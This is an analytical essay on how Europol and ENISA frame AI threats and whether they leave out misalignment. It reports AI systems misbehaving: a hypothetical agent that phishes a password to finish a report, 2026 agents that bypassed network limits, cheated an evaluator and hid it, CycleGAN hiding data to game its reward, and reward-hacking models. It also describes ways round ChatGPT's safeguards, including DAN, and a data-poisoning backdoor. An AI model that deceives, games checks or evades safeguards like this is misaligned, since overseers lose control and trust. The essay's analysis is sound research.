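# How European security agencies describe AI threats, and whether they leave out misalignment

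## Misuse, malfunction and misalignment in threat reports

Several public bodies in Europe publish reports on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Europol, the European Union's police agency, helps member states' police forces share intelligence and run joint investigations. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises governments and companies on protecting their networks. National cybersecurity agencies, such as Germany's BSI, France's ANSSI and Britain's NCSC, issue technical guidance and help with serious incidents. Domestic intelligence services, such as Britain's MI5, look for spies, terrorists and saboteurs.

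Much of what these bodies publish is threat assessments, periodic official reports that rank dangers to guide policy and operations. Europol's assessment of serious and organised crime, for example, comes out every four years, and EU ministers draw on it when choosing which kinds of crime police forces will tackle jointly. A threat assessment usually identifies a threat actor (the person, group or state considered responsible for a hostile act), describes its methods and recommends countermeasures. This format works well for ransomware gangs, but it is less clear how to fit in harm that nobody intended.

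Since 2019 the agencies have written about AI mostly as something that criminals and hostile states use or attack. It is hard to tell whether they have left out harm that an AI system causes without an attacker, partly because people classify AI risks differently and partly because "left out" can mean several things.

### One phishing email, four explanations

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that began with the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, defines generative AI as AI that creates new content, such as text, images or audio, by learning patterns from existing data. A large language model is an AI model that developers train on large amounts of text so that it can write, translate or summarise. An AI agent plans and carries out many steps with software tools, such as a browser or a mail account, with little supervision.

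Phishing means using deceptive messages or fake websites to get people to give away passwords and other sensitive data. For example, an AI system might write an email that appears to come from an insurance company's IT department and asks an employee to log in through a link.

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses a working AI system for a bad purpose. For example, a criminal might ask a language model to write a convincing fake notice from a corporate IT department, and the model does so.

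Alternatively, the insurer's own mail assistant sent it because an outsider had hidden instructions in a message the assistant was processing. Security specialists call this prompt injection. Bengio and colleagues note that it is particularly hard to defend against, since the hostile text arrives through outside content that neither the user nor the developer controls. Here the harm comes from an attack on AI, in which a person tampers with an AI system, for example through its training data or inputs.

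In a malfunction, the system fails at its intended task with no attacker involved. For example, the IT department might ask the assistant to send out a genuine notice about passwords, and the assistant might invent a login address that happens to lead to a stranger's website. Chatbots have already cited nonexistent court precedents and described a bereavement fare that the airline did not offer.

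The last possibility is an agent whose users have told it to complete an overdue report, but which lacks access to one of the databases it needs. It writes to the employee in the IT department's name, collects her password, opens the database and delivers the report on time. The agent did not malfunction, and nobody told it to deceive her. This is misalignment, which means that an AI system competently pursues something its developers and users did not intend.

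The insurance company is invented, but agents have done comparable things. Between May and July 2026, agents in cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* states in its summary that no human directed the individual steps. The brief is by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up.

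Neither the employee nor an investigator who has only the email can tell which of these things happened, but the remedies differ a good deal. Police can look for the criminal or for the author of the hidden text. The only remedy for the invented address is better testing, and the deceptive agent requires some mixture of different training, tighter permissions and closer monitoring. An assessment built around threat actors has an obvious place for misuse and attacks on AI, but not for malfunction or misalignment.

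### Misuse, accident and structure

Researchers had a rougher version of this scheme before most of the agencies began writing about AI. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) notes that the risks were usually divided into misuse and accident. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives, as in automated phishing. Accident meant harm from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

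They objected that both labels direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. Policy then concentrates on the same step, with guidelines for engineers and punishment for culprits. They proposed adding a structural perspective, to examine how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions and how that situation makes harm from technology more likely. On this view, the cause is structural if the risk would have stayed about the same whoever was in charge, while misuse or accident is a fair description if changing one person's behaviour would have removed most of the risk.

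Their best example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors when the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Careers and market pressure thus had a good deal to do with an accident that had looked technical.

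The word "accident" has also drawn objections. In a LessWrong forum discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter takes the post to mean that a disaster nobody intended could still come from negligence, and so would fit neither label well. The AI researcher Rohin Shah replies that "accident" need not excuse anyone, because people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thinks the word "structural" is the one that suggests no particular person or firm was in the wrong. The disagreement is partly about wording, but it matters for threat reports because an agency that files an incident under "accident" may seem to be saying that there is nobody to pursue.

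The 2019 scheme does not separate misalignment from other accidents. Its phrase "behaving in unintended ways" covers both the invented web address and the agent that steals a password, so an agency could write at length about accidents and never mention misalignment.

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. They divide malfunctions into reliability challenges and loss of control, and place misalignment under loss of control, so they separate misalignment from reliability problems only at the second level of the classification. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI and include effects on jobs and on people's capacity to make their own decisions.

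| Category | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use |
| Attack on AI | No class of its own | No class of its own; treated under cyberattacks and reliability |
| Malfunction | Accident | Malfunctions: reliability challenges |
| Misalignment | Accident | Malfunctions: loss of control |
| Outside these four | Structure | Systemic risks (a partial match) |

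On their account, misalignment can arise when developers reward an imperfect measure of what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Misalignment can also arise when a system learns the wrong lesson from its training. One game-playing agent was trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

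Loss of control is often mentioned together with misalignment, but it means something different: people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for it: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. The more common worry is that the propensity might come from misalignment, but a person could also build or instruct a system to undermine human control, out of malice or from a belief that AI should be free of that control. A threat report can therefore warn of loss of control through sabotage without addressing misalignment.

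How near loss of control seems depends partly on the definition. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reserved the term for situations in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Using evidence up to December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities. In September, the UN panel's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) used a less demanding definition: humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the February review and co-chairs the panel, said in the release that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and a permissive environment had all come together in a real system that summer. The panel did not predict severe loss of control. Still, loss of control no longer counts as a laboratory concern, as it did when some of the agencies'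 reports appeared, and it would be unfair to judge a report from 2020 by what was known in late 2026.

### What a frame does

An agency can mention a risk but give it little prominence. The standard account of how this happens comes from the communication scholar Entman (1993), in *Framing*. He defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient (noticeable, meaningful or memorable to the audience) in a text, so as to promote a particular view of it. A frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement and American support for the other side as the remedy.

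Malicious-actor framing describes AI risk as something a hostile human does with AI or to AI. It can give a simple account of that risk, in which the problem is crime or sabotage, the people who commit it are its cause and are to blame, and the remedy is better policing and stronger defences. Securitisation theory, which studies how officials turn an issue into a security threat, addresses why agencies prefer this frame.

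Entman argues that what a frame omits may guide an audience as much as what it includes. He cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same options by the number of people who would die, 22 per cent chose it.

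Entman argues that counting mentions is misleading because it treats every mention as equally influential, and that scattered facts that conflict with the dominant frame do not amount to a challenge to it. In a threat report, one sentence on unintended behaviour in a long chapter on cybercriminals would mean the report was not completely silent on misalignment, but it would not change the dominant frame. Entman also warns that salience depends on the reader as well as the text, so finding a frame in a document does not show that it influenced anyone.

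Misalignment is also a frame, and some critics reject it. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the UN panel treated the OpenAI incident mainly as a failure of the model, and so shifted blame away from the company that built and ran it. They argue that the system worked as designed, because an agent given a target, no permitted way to reach it and no enforced rules will predictably take a harmful shortcut. They propose corporate liability as the remedy. The two accounts describe the same events but differ on nearly everything on Entman's list.

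The accounts are more compatible than that title suggests. A company can be careless and its agents misaligned in the same incident, and the panel itself gave overlooked cybersecurity basics as the immediate lesson. But Tucker and colleagues have a point that applies to any agency thinking of adding misalignment to its list of threats. Investigators who blame hackers can miss a fault in the AI, and if they blame the AI they can also miss that a person was responsible.

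### Omission, delegation and crowding out

According to an article in HSToday, an American outlet on homeland security, problems of control, such as whether an AI system's decisions match human goals, "are not as prominent in the discussion of risk" as they might be, and could turn out at least as dangerous as threats from "nefarious actors". This does not establish that the agencies ignore misalignment, or the separate claim that their interest in hackers comes at its expense. They may instead leave the subject to somebody else.

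A report omits a risk if the risk falls within its stated subject but does not appear in it. Showing this requires reading the whole text, including annexes, and looking for the idea as well as the word, since a report may describe an agent that exceeds its instructions without using the term "misalignment". It also requires establishing the report's subject. Leaving out misalignment is an omission in a report whose title covers AI threats in general, but not in one that officials commissioned on how criminals use AI.

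Delegation means that an agency leaves a risk to another body. The evidence for it is mostly outside the report, in a law or mandate that assigns the subject to another body and in proof that this body actually deals with it. In the EU, one candidate is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which includes loss of control among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The best evidence is an explicit statement that a subject has been left to another body, like the one in Bengio and colleagues' review. They explain that they have narrowed its scope since 2025, list bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the subjects they dropped, and name the UN panel as a body that considers the broader concerns. An agency that gives no such notice may still have delegated the subject, but this needs proof, and the omission is a gap if no other body has taken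 the subject up.

Crowding out is the most ambitious of the three claims because it is causal. The claim is that attention to one risk reduces the attention or resources that another receives. Close reading cannot establish that. It would require evidence such as budgets, staff numbers or legislative time, compared across countries or before and after a change of emphasis, and some reason to think that misalignment would otherwise have received more. Testimony from officials who dropped the subject to concentrate on attackers would help. So would an experiment in which policymakers read differently framed reports and then divided a budget, although the Kahneman and Tversky result falls far short of showing how a ministry behaves.

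Other threats can crowd out misalignment even when a report covers it well, because the agency could still spend all its money elsewhere. Attention to attackers might also incidentally reduce the risk from misalignment. If a cybersecurity agency tells companies to restrict what an AI agent may open, send or delete to protect against prompt injection, the same restrictions also limit what a misaligned agent could do.

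## Europol's first reports on AI, 2019 to 2023

On 18 July 2019 Europol published a report on technology and crime called *Do Criminals Dream of Electric Sheep?* The title adapts that of Philip K. Dick's 1968 novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, in which a bounty hunter chases rogue androids. Europol's early work on AI is mostly about criminals.

### Criminals, police and wiretaps

The 2019 report covered AI alongside quantum computing, 5G mobile networks, the dark web, cryptocurrencies, connected devices, 3D printing and genetics, according to *Europol Report on Disruptive Technologies and Future Crime* (Riehle, 2019).

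According to ZDNet's *AI, quantum computing and 5G could make criminals more dangerous than ever*, Europol expected criminals to use AI to choose promising targets for phishing and to tailor the emails and replies. It also expected AI to let people with little expertise run sophisticated campaigns. Europol worried about deepfakes, synthetic video or audio that imitates a real person, and mentioned reports that fraudsters had already faked the voices of chief executives. A Reuters interview with Europol's director, Catherine De Bolle, published in Lincoln Daily News, also mentions the threats of fake news and of terrorists turning self-driving cars or drones into weapons.

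Nearly all of this is misuse, although a terrorist who hacked someone else's self-driving car would be attacking an AI system. Self-driving cars can also kill people without a terrorist's involvement, as one of Uber's did the year before.

Europol also saw AI as a tool for the police. It could make devices and networks more secure, and algorithms that process large amounts of data could help officers analyse, detect or even anticipate crimes. According to Riehle, Europol concluded that the new technologies offered the police opportunities as great as the challenges.

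Neither Europol's announcement nor these press accounts give an example of AI doing harm by itself. But summaries this short can easily omit a paragraph on unreliable software, so they cannot show that Europol left the subject out.

One of Europol's requests concerned telephone networks more than AI. On 4G networks, police could listen to suspects' phones and track them. Europol expected 5G to make it harder for police to locate devices by their SIM card identifiers, while end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and the recipient can undo, made messages harder to intercept. It therefore wanted police forces to work closely with telecom companies, so "that lawful interception by design becomes (and stays) part of that evolution", meaning that engineers would build police access into the networks from the start.

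De Bolle told Reuters that police agencies "were not vocal enough" while companies and policymakers were discussing 5G, and that Europol needed a seat where technical standards are set. She also wanted to double Europol's annual budget of 138 million euros by 2027. In *Do criminals dream of electric sheep?*, Europol's announcement of the report, Marcolla wrote that legislators should hear from the police when they draft rules on access to data and interception. The report was thus partly a bid for influence over how technology develops.

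In *Disruptive technologies*, a commentator on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog wondered whether Europol was offering "a new (in)security narrative for technology". The commentator does not define the phrase, but the argument suggests its meaning. In business studies, "disruptive technologies" originally meant inventions that displace established firms. Europol applied the term to a contest between criminals and police, in which encryption mainly helps criminals hide.

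Encryption also protects everyone else. After a deadly shooting in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI wanted Apple to unlock the attacker's encrypted iPhone. Apple refused, partly because it feared that weaker security would expose all iPhone users to hackers. Interception by design has the same problem, since criminals may find the access that engineers built for the police.

The blog's Dutch example comes closer to AI. Police gained access to some 3.6 million messages from Ennetcom, a firm whose encrypted phones were popular with criminals, and had to filter them. The commentator asks how police chose their search terms and whether the searches covered evidence that would help the accused. If an AI system did the filtering and missed such evidence, a malfunction could harm a defendant with no attacker involved. The commentator does not raise this possibility. The blog's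 objections to Europol's framing came within months, but they concerned privacy, evidence and access to justice, not the reasons an AI safety researcher would give.

### Uses and abuses

The 2020 report, *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, dealt only with AI. Europol produced it with Trend Micro, a company that sells protection against malware, and UNICRI, a UN institute for research on crime and justice. UNICRI (2020) announced the report on 19 November. It began with the question "Has anyone witnessed any examples of criminals abusing artificial intelligence?" The partners combined their own research with a workshop in March 2020 that brought in members of an international police taskforce on cybercrime, the International Criminal Court and several of the groups that advise Europol's cybercrime centre.

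The credits list three writers from Trend Micro, two from UNICRI and two from Europol but do not match them to chapters, so nobody outside the project can say for certain who wrote which part. Trend Micro published the report, and some of the malware searches took place in its databases, so the company was fairly clearly involved in that work. It would be unwise to treat any one scenario as Europol's particular view.

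The partners distinguish malicious uses of AI from malicious abuses. In a use, criminals employ AI to further an attack, for instance by automating it or improving their malware. In an abuse, they attack an existing AI system to break or circumvent it, for instance by hacking a smart home assistant. This is almost exactly the distinction between misuse and attacks on AI, but the partners do not keep to it very strictly. They discuss malware that calls on commercial AI services under abuse, although by their own definition it would be a use, and they write of the "abuse" of deepfakes throughout.

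They also separated the present, for which they required documented cases or research, from the future, for which they had neither. They acknowledged that the evidence for the present was thin. They searched VirusTotal, an online service that checks files for malware, for malicious files containing traces of three popular machine-learning toolkits, and found none after removing false positives. They then searched Trend Micro's records for malware that connected to AI services in the cloud, and again found nothing. They noted that this did not prove that no such malware existed, but most of the attacks they could describe were theoretical or came from security researchers' demonstrations.

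Criminals on underground forums could also rent software for solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, for about 54 dollars a week. Some users advertised bots that imitated human listeners on the music service Spotify to earn money from particular songs. Others discussed tools that analyzed leaked passwords to learn how people vary their passwords.

The clearest losses came from voice cloning. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm transferred nearly 200,000 pounds after a call from someone who sounded like a chief executive he knew. *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a November 2021 presentation by three of the report's writers (Sancho, Eira and Klayn, 2021), added a 35-million-dollar bank heist that also involved voice cloning. The partners were right to take this kind of misuse seriously while it was still rare.

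Many of the future scenarios are misuse as well. A scammer could automate the first few emails to each victim and step in only when someone seemed likely to pay. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in June 2020, could help criminals write convincing phishing emails in less popular languages or imitate a chief executive's style from a few samples. Automated phone calls could use the voice of a friend in distress, and ransomware could select its own targets.

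Other scenarios involve attacks on AI. The artist James Bridle used salt to draw a trap of road markings that a self-driving car programmed to obey them could enter but not leave. A small piece of black tape on a 35-mile-an-hour sign caused an image recognition system to read it as 85 in 58 per cent of cases. The artist Simon Weckert pulled a cart with 99 active phones through German streets, and Google Maps registered the phones as a traffic jam and sent real cars elsewhere. The partners were concerned that criminals might use similar tricks to delay the police or an ambulance.

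Each of these examples starts with an error that the system makes by itself in unusual conditions. The partners acknowledge that Weckert was acting legitimately. They were interested in the errors because a criminal could cause them on purpose, which is reasonable in a report on malicious abuse, but a self-driving car can also encounter a damaged sign that nobody has tampered with.

### A network that learned to cheat

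One of the examples from 2020 describes misalignment without using the term. In 2017 researchers from Stanford and Google studied CycleGAN, which turned satellite photographs into maps and the maps back into photographs. CycleGAN is a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. A map leaves out much of what a photograph contains, so the researchers expected the reconstructed photographs to lack some features, but they closely resembled the originals. CycleGAN had hidden the missing details in the map as patterns of noise and used them to reconstruct the photograph.

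CycleGAN's training rewarded a close match between the original photograph and the reconstruction, and the network achieved one in a way its developers had not intended. Bengio and colleagues attribute this kind of problem to developers rewarding an imperfect measure of what they want.

Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol write that the network "learned how to cheat". They then describe its ability to hide information as "a vulnerability that could be useful for malicious actors", who might conceal data in images. They add, in a single sentence, that incautious developers might not realise a network was embedding their personal information, which is a danger even without an attacker. They do not consider what other shortcuts a network might take to get a good score.

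They treat ordinary malfunctions in much the same way. A spam filter based on deep learning may block a legitimate message, and engineers will struggle to correct it because they cannot tell from its numbers why it did so. The partners use this example to explain how criminals could hide malicious changes inside an AI model. They also note that high-speed trading algorithms exaggerate market movements, and that sudden crashes can shake investors' confidence. Here too, the further risk they describe arises if criminals exploit the situation.

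In the conclusion, they write that automating everyday life "inevitably brings with it a possible loss of control" over parts of it. They immediately turn to the larger attack surface (the parts of a system that an attacker can reach) and new kinds of attack, such as stock market manipulation. They seem to mean that people hand tasks over to machines, which is much less than what Bengio and colleagues mean by loss of control.

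The report's title names malicious uses and abuses as its subject, and the report covers them at length, so this is not strictly an omission. Some of the recommendations would also help when there is no attacker. The partners want developers to test AI systems in controlled environments to make them as accurate as possible, and they want effective oversight of AI that the police use. Still, they had a good example of misalignment and understood it well enough to call it cheating, but they treated it as a technique for criminals, roughly as one would expect from Entman's account of framing.

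### Asking ChatGPT for help with crime

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Europol's Innovation Lab, which follows new technologies on behalf of the police, held a series of workshops on how criminals could abuse large language models and how the models might help investigators. It invited Europol's specialists in operational analysis, organised crime, cybercrime, counterterrorism and information technology. On 27 March 2023, Europol published the results in a short report, *ChatGPT* (2023), subtitled *The impact of Large Language Models on Law Enforcement*. It kept a longer version for police forces.

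The specialists found their criminal use cases with GPT-3.5, which then ran the public version of ChatGPT. That same month OpenAI released GPT-4, which it described as less likely to respond to requests for disallowed content. Europol checked the use cases again and found that all of them still worked with GPT-4, whose potentially harmful answers were more advanced in some cases. This result matters to anyone who hoped that each new model would be safer than the last, but its strength is hard to judge because the public version of the report does not give the prompts, the number of attempts or how often either model refused.

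Europol was most concerned about fraud and impersonation. Clumsy grammar used to give many phishing emails away, but with ChatGPT someone with only basic English could imitate a company or a particular person. The specialists also found uses in terrorism, such as learning about terrorist financing, and in producing propaganda. A person who knew nothing about a type of crime, from burglary to child sexual abuse, could ask ChatGPT for an introduction and then for specific steps. Europol conceded that all this information was already freely available online, but ChatGPT let criminals get it faster and ask follow-up questions.

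ChatGPT could produce basic cybercrime tools, such as phishing pages, for people who could not program. Europol states that malicious actors quickly used it to create malware. The example it gives is a demonstration by researchers at the security company Check Point, who used ChatGPT to build a complete attack, from the deceptive email to remote control of the victim's computer. This is good evidence that ChatGPT could help with malware, but it only rather weakly supports the claim that criminals were already using it that way.

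The safeguards did not impress the specialists. OpenAI's moderation system checked text for sexual, hateful or violent content and for the promotion of self-harm. Users could get round it by asking for the answer as code, having ChatGPT speak as a fictional character, or replacing the words that triggered a refusal. If they broke a request for malicious code into small steps, ChatGPT did not detect the purpose and helped write it. There were also jailbreaks, sets of instructions designed to remove all the model's restrictions. The best known was DAN ("Do Anything Now"), though OpenAI had closed the original loophole and Europol knew of no working version when it wrote. A jailbreak is an attack on an AI system, usually made in order to misuse it.

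Under the heading "Limitations", Europol warns that ChatGPT's answers sound very plausible but are often inaccurate or wrong, and explains that ChatGPT works from patterns in language without really understanding its meaning. It adds that the answers can be biased and come without references, and that most of the training data goes no further than September 2021. The last item, which Europol calls the biggest limitation, is that ChatGPT declines to answer questions classified as harmful or biased. Europol therefore treats both false answers and safety refusals as things that make the tool less useful.

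Europol does not seem to have been very worried about the false answers. A box near the beginning of the report explains AI, neural networks and deep learning, and a note below it says the definitions came from ChatGPT.

The problem looks somewhat more serious when Europol discusses police use of models. It recommends that officers learn to judge the accuracy and possible biases of a model's output, and that forces investigate biases in any model of their own before using it. Europol also asks how to ensure that generated content is accurate, but leaves the question open. It gives no example of an officer relying on an invented fact, though it gives many of criminals receiving good advice.

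At least one reader repeated this difference in emphasis. Riehle's summary for criminal lawyers, *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement*, covers the workshops, the weak safeguards and the kinds of crime, but not the false answers. The omission fits Entman's point about scattered facts.

Europol expected models to become more powerful as large technology companies invested in them, as Microsoft had already announced it would do with 10 billion dollars. It said that chatbots might be combined with deepfake systems, and that criminals might host "dark LLMs" with no safeguards, perhaps trained on particularly harmful data. Europol also asked whether chatbot services might expose users' personal information, which could happen without an attacker. It expected later models to connect to many other applications, but did not discuss whether a model might use those connections to do harm without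 being told to.

Whether leaving out misalignment counts as an omission depends on how one defines the report's subject. Europol wanted to raise awareness of misuse and also to promote safe and trustworthy AI systems, according to the press release reproduced in Otto Schmidt's *The criminal use of ChatGPT* (2023). The report's subtitle is broader still. In the conclusion, however, Europol describes the report as an overview of workshops on potential misuse. This narrower description fits the contents better, and under it a chapter on misalignment would have been out of place.

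### What the workshops could find

In the table, "press accounts" are the articles by ZDNet, Riehle and Reuters on the 2019 report.

| Category | 2019 | 2020 | 2023, public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Tailored phishing, deepfake fraud, fake news | Automated scams, cloned voices, password guessing | Phishing, propaganda, simple malware, advice on crimes |
| Attack on AI | Possibly, if terrorists hack self-driving cars | Altered road signs, false sensor data, tampered models | Jailbreaks, as a step towards misuse |
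| Malfunction | No example in the announcement or press accounts | Misfiled emails, market crashes; mostly as openings for criminals | False and biased answers; mostly as a limitation |
| Misalignment | No example in the announcement or press accounts | CycleGAN's hidden data; as a technique for criminals | None |

The questions Europol asked explain much of the lower half of the table. A workshop on how criminals could abuse a tool is a good way to establish that an abuse is possible, because a single success is enough. If a fraud specialist asks ChatGPT for a convincing letter from a bank and gets one, that shows it can be done. Europol brought together people who knew very different kinds of crime, so they probably thought of uses that OpenAI's testers had missed. The exercise also took few enough resources that it could be repeated when GPT-4 came out.

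This kind of test is much less good at establishing how large a danger is. Europol would have needed a comparison, for instance between novices with ChatGPT and novices with a search engine, since the information was available to both. Europol also tested the model with experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and rephrase the question, although it was worried about criminals with no previous knowledge. A novice might follow bad instructions and fail. ChatGPT's tendency to invent things therefore directly affects how much it helps criminals, but Europol does not make this connection.

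Such a workshop can reveal little about harm that arises without a malicious user, because every trial begins with someone pretending to want something bad. If the model complies, that counts as a danger, and a refusal counts as a working safeguard. If the model makes something up, the error seems harmless because it only wastes the pretend criminal's time. To find malfunctions, the specialists would have had to give ChatGPT ordinary tasks and check its answers against the facts.

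Testing for misalignment would have required a different exercise, in which a model gets a goal, software tools and enough time, and observers watch whether it does things nobody asked for. The ChatGPT that Europol tested answered a question and waited for the next one, so there was little to observe. The idea was not obscure, however. Europol cites the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4, a document on the model's risks and safety tests, which describes early tests of whether GPT-4 could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The testers found GPT-4 ineffective at these tasks, so Europol had little reason to pursue the matter in March 2023.

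The workshops also covered how ChatGPT could help investigators, which might well have turned up malfunctions. For example, an analyst who asks ChatGPT for a summary of a case file will eventually find a detail in the summary that is not in the file. The public version has a chapter on criminal use cases but none on police ones, so any such errors the specialists recorded are presumably in the version for police forces. In 2024 Europol published a report on AI in law enforcement that, according to eucrim's *Spotlight Europol Report*, did discuss discrimination, a harm that a police algorithm can cause without anyone attacking it.

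## ENISA's catalogue of AI threats and its annual reports

In December 2020, ENISA published *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*, a catalogue of things that can go wrong with AI. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol had published their report on criminals a few weeks earlier, and it started with the people who might misuse or attack AI. ENISA started with the things an organisation would want to protect, and many of the threats it found don't require an attacker.

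A working group of outside experts reviewed the catalogue. Its members came from Germany's BSI, the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, Italy's data protection authority, several universities, and companies such as Airbus and Mastercard. Europol's cybercrime centre had an observer in the group.

### Assets, threats and actors

ENISA took its method from ISO 27005, a widely used standard for managing information security risks. Under this standard, a risk emerges when threats "abuse vulnerabilities of assets to generate harm for the organisation". An asset is anything valuable enough to need protection, and a vulnerability is a weakness in it.

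One of ENISA's examples involves a surveillance camera with software that recognises people in images. The pictures used to train the software are an asset, and loose control over who can add to them is a vulnerability. An attacker adds a picture containing a particular pattern of pixels and labels it "policeman". Once the camera is in use, he walks past it carrying a gun and wearing a T-shirt with the same pattern, and no alarm goes off.

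To find such threats systematically, ENISA first described the life of a typical machine-learning system, from choosing a business goal to collecting data, training the model, deploying it and maintaining it. It then listed the assets at each stage in six groups: data, models, people and firms, processes, computing tools, and documents or records such as lists of who may open which file.

ENISA next asked how each asset could lose a property that security depends on. The traditional properties are confidentiality (only the right people can see the data), integrity (the data and software are uncorrupted) and availability (the system works when people need it). ENISA added others that matter particularly for AI, such as safety, robustness and explainability, but it derived the effects on these from effects on the traditional three. For example, a loss of integrity or availability may reduce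 safety. ENISA mostly left identifying vulnerabilities to later studies, because a system's vulnerabilities depend on what it is used for.

The threat actors ENISA lists are all human: criminals, company insiders, states, terrorists, hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause), unskilled hackers who use other people's programs, and business competitors. Insiders are the only ones who sometimes do harm by accident, for instance by corrupting a dataset. ENISA mentions groups that worry about the dangers of AI, but only because they might hack an AI system for publicity.

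### What counts as AI security

ENISA distinguishes three relations between AI and cybersecurity: protecting AI systems ("cybersecurity for AI"), using AI for defence ("AI to support cybersecurity"), and using AI for attacks ("malicious use of AI"). Malicious use also includes attacks on AI systems, so it overlaps with the first category. ENISA put most of its effort into protecting AI, arguing that AI must be secure before anyone can trust it for anything else.

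ENISA's view of protecting AI covers poor testing and changes in a system's surroundings as well as deliberate attacks. It explains in a footnote that these changes include natural variations as well as physical attacks. A self-driving car that misreads a weathered road sign would therefore be a security problem even if nobody had tampered with the sign. Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol had discussed misread signs only as something a criminal could cause.

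In the introduction, ENISA warns that AI "may lead to unexpected outcomes" and that people may also tamper with it. Unexpected outcomes don't require an attacker, but when ENISA repeats the warning in the chapter on threats, it presents them as an example of malicious attacks and cites sources on deepfakes, doctored road signs and attacks on medical AI. ENISA explains the warning most fully in a passage on data protection. It writes that designers can never foresee all the circumstances that might impair an AI system, and that individuals are exposed to the system's unexpected behaviour if nobody properly constrains its outputs.

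ENISA excluded the ethics of AI, explaining that an expert group set up by the European Commission had already covered it. That was a good reason to leave ethics to another body, but it does not obviously apply to misalignment. An agent that steals a password to finish its work raises ethical questions, but password theft is also an ordinary security problem.

### Floods, bad data and vendor lock-in

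ENISA counted 74 threats and sorted them into eight categories. The annex that describes the threats has 96 entries because some appear in more than one category.

| Category | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nefarious activity and abuse | 39 | Poisoned training data |
| Eavesdropping, interception and hijacking | 5 | Data stolen in transit |
| Physical attacks | 5 | Sabotaged computers |
| Unintentional damage | 19 | Unrepresentative data |
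| Failures or malfunctions | 15 | No checks on data quality |
| Outages | 2 | A network failure |
| Disasters | 2 | A flood |
| Legal | 9 | Dependence on a single supplier |

ENISA's catalogue has 49 entries in its attack categories and 38 in categories that need no attacker, namely unintentional damage, failures, outages and disasters. So at least one European security agency, ENISA in 2020, did not consider only attackers. EU law allowed this, since its definition of a cyber threat also covers events that nobody intended.

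These numbers make the balance look slightly more even than it is, because ENISA copied some descriptions from one category to another without adapting them. The entry on weak labelling, listed under failures, explains which labels an adversary would want to change. One entry under unintentional damage describes threats that "aim at" compromising an algorithm, which implies intent. Conversely, the nefarious activity category includes users who misunderstand what a model can do.

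Many of the entries are clearly about accidents. Data owners may pass on their own biases. A model may fit most people well but make bad predictions about a minority, or get worse after a computer crash. A hospital may lack the computing power for a system that has to respond immediately. ENISA also lists a company's failure to understand what AI is, and dependence on a single supplier, which it acknowledges may not be a cybersecurity threat at all.

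### Where an unintended goal would fit

None of the 96 entries describes misalignment, though several describe mistakes that can lead to it. The game-playing agent in Bengio and colleagues' review kept going to where the coin used to be. This failure would fit under "Lack of sufficient representation in data", because the coin had never moved during training. The AI systems that learned to convince their evaluators without being right more often were trained on unreliable human judgements, which is roughly what ENISA means by weak labelling.

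CycleGAN, the network that hid details of a photograph in a map, is harder to place in ENISA's catalogue. It loosely fits the entry "Weak requirements analysis", which covers projects whose developers specify what they want without thinking enough about the setting. CycleGAN's developers asked for a good reconstruction of the photograph but did not rule out hiding details in the map to produce it. ENISA, however, was thinking mainly of bias and leaked information.

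ENISA's closest wording to misalignment is under "Erroneous configuration of models", where it warns of "a mismatch between the goal and the model". The goal here is the user's, and the mismatch arises because the user has picked an unsuitable model. ENISA names lack of expertise as the main cause and expects discrimination or poor performance to follow. All these entries deal with systems that work badly, but a misaligned system may work very well, and better performance could then make the harm worse.

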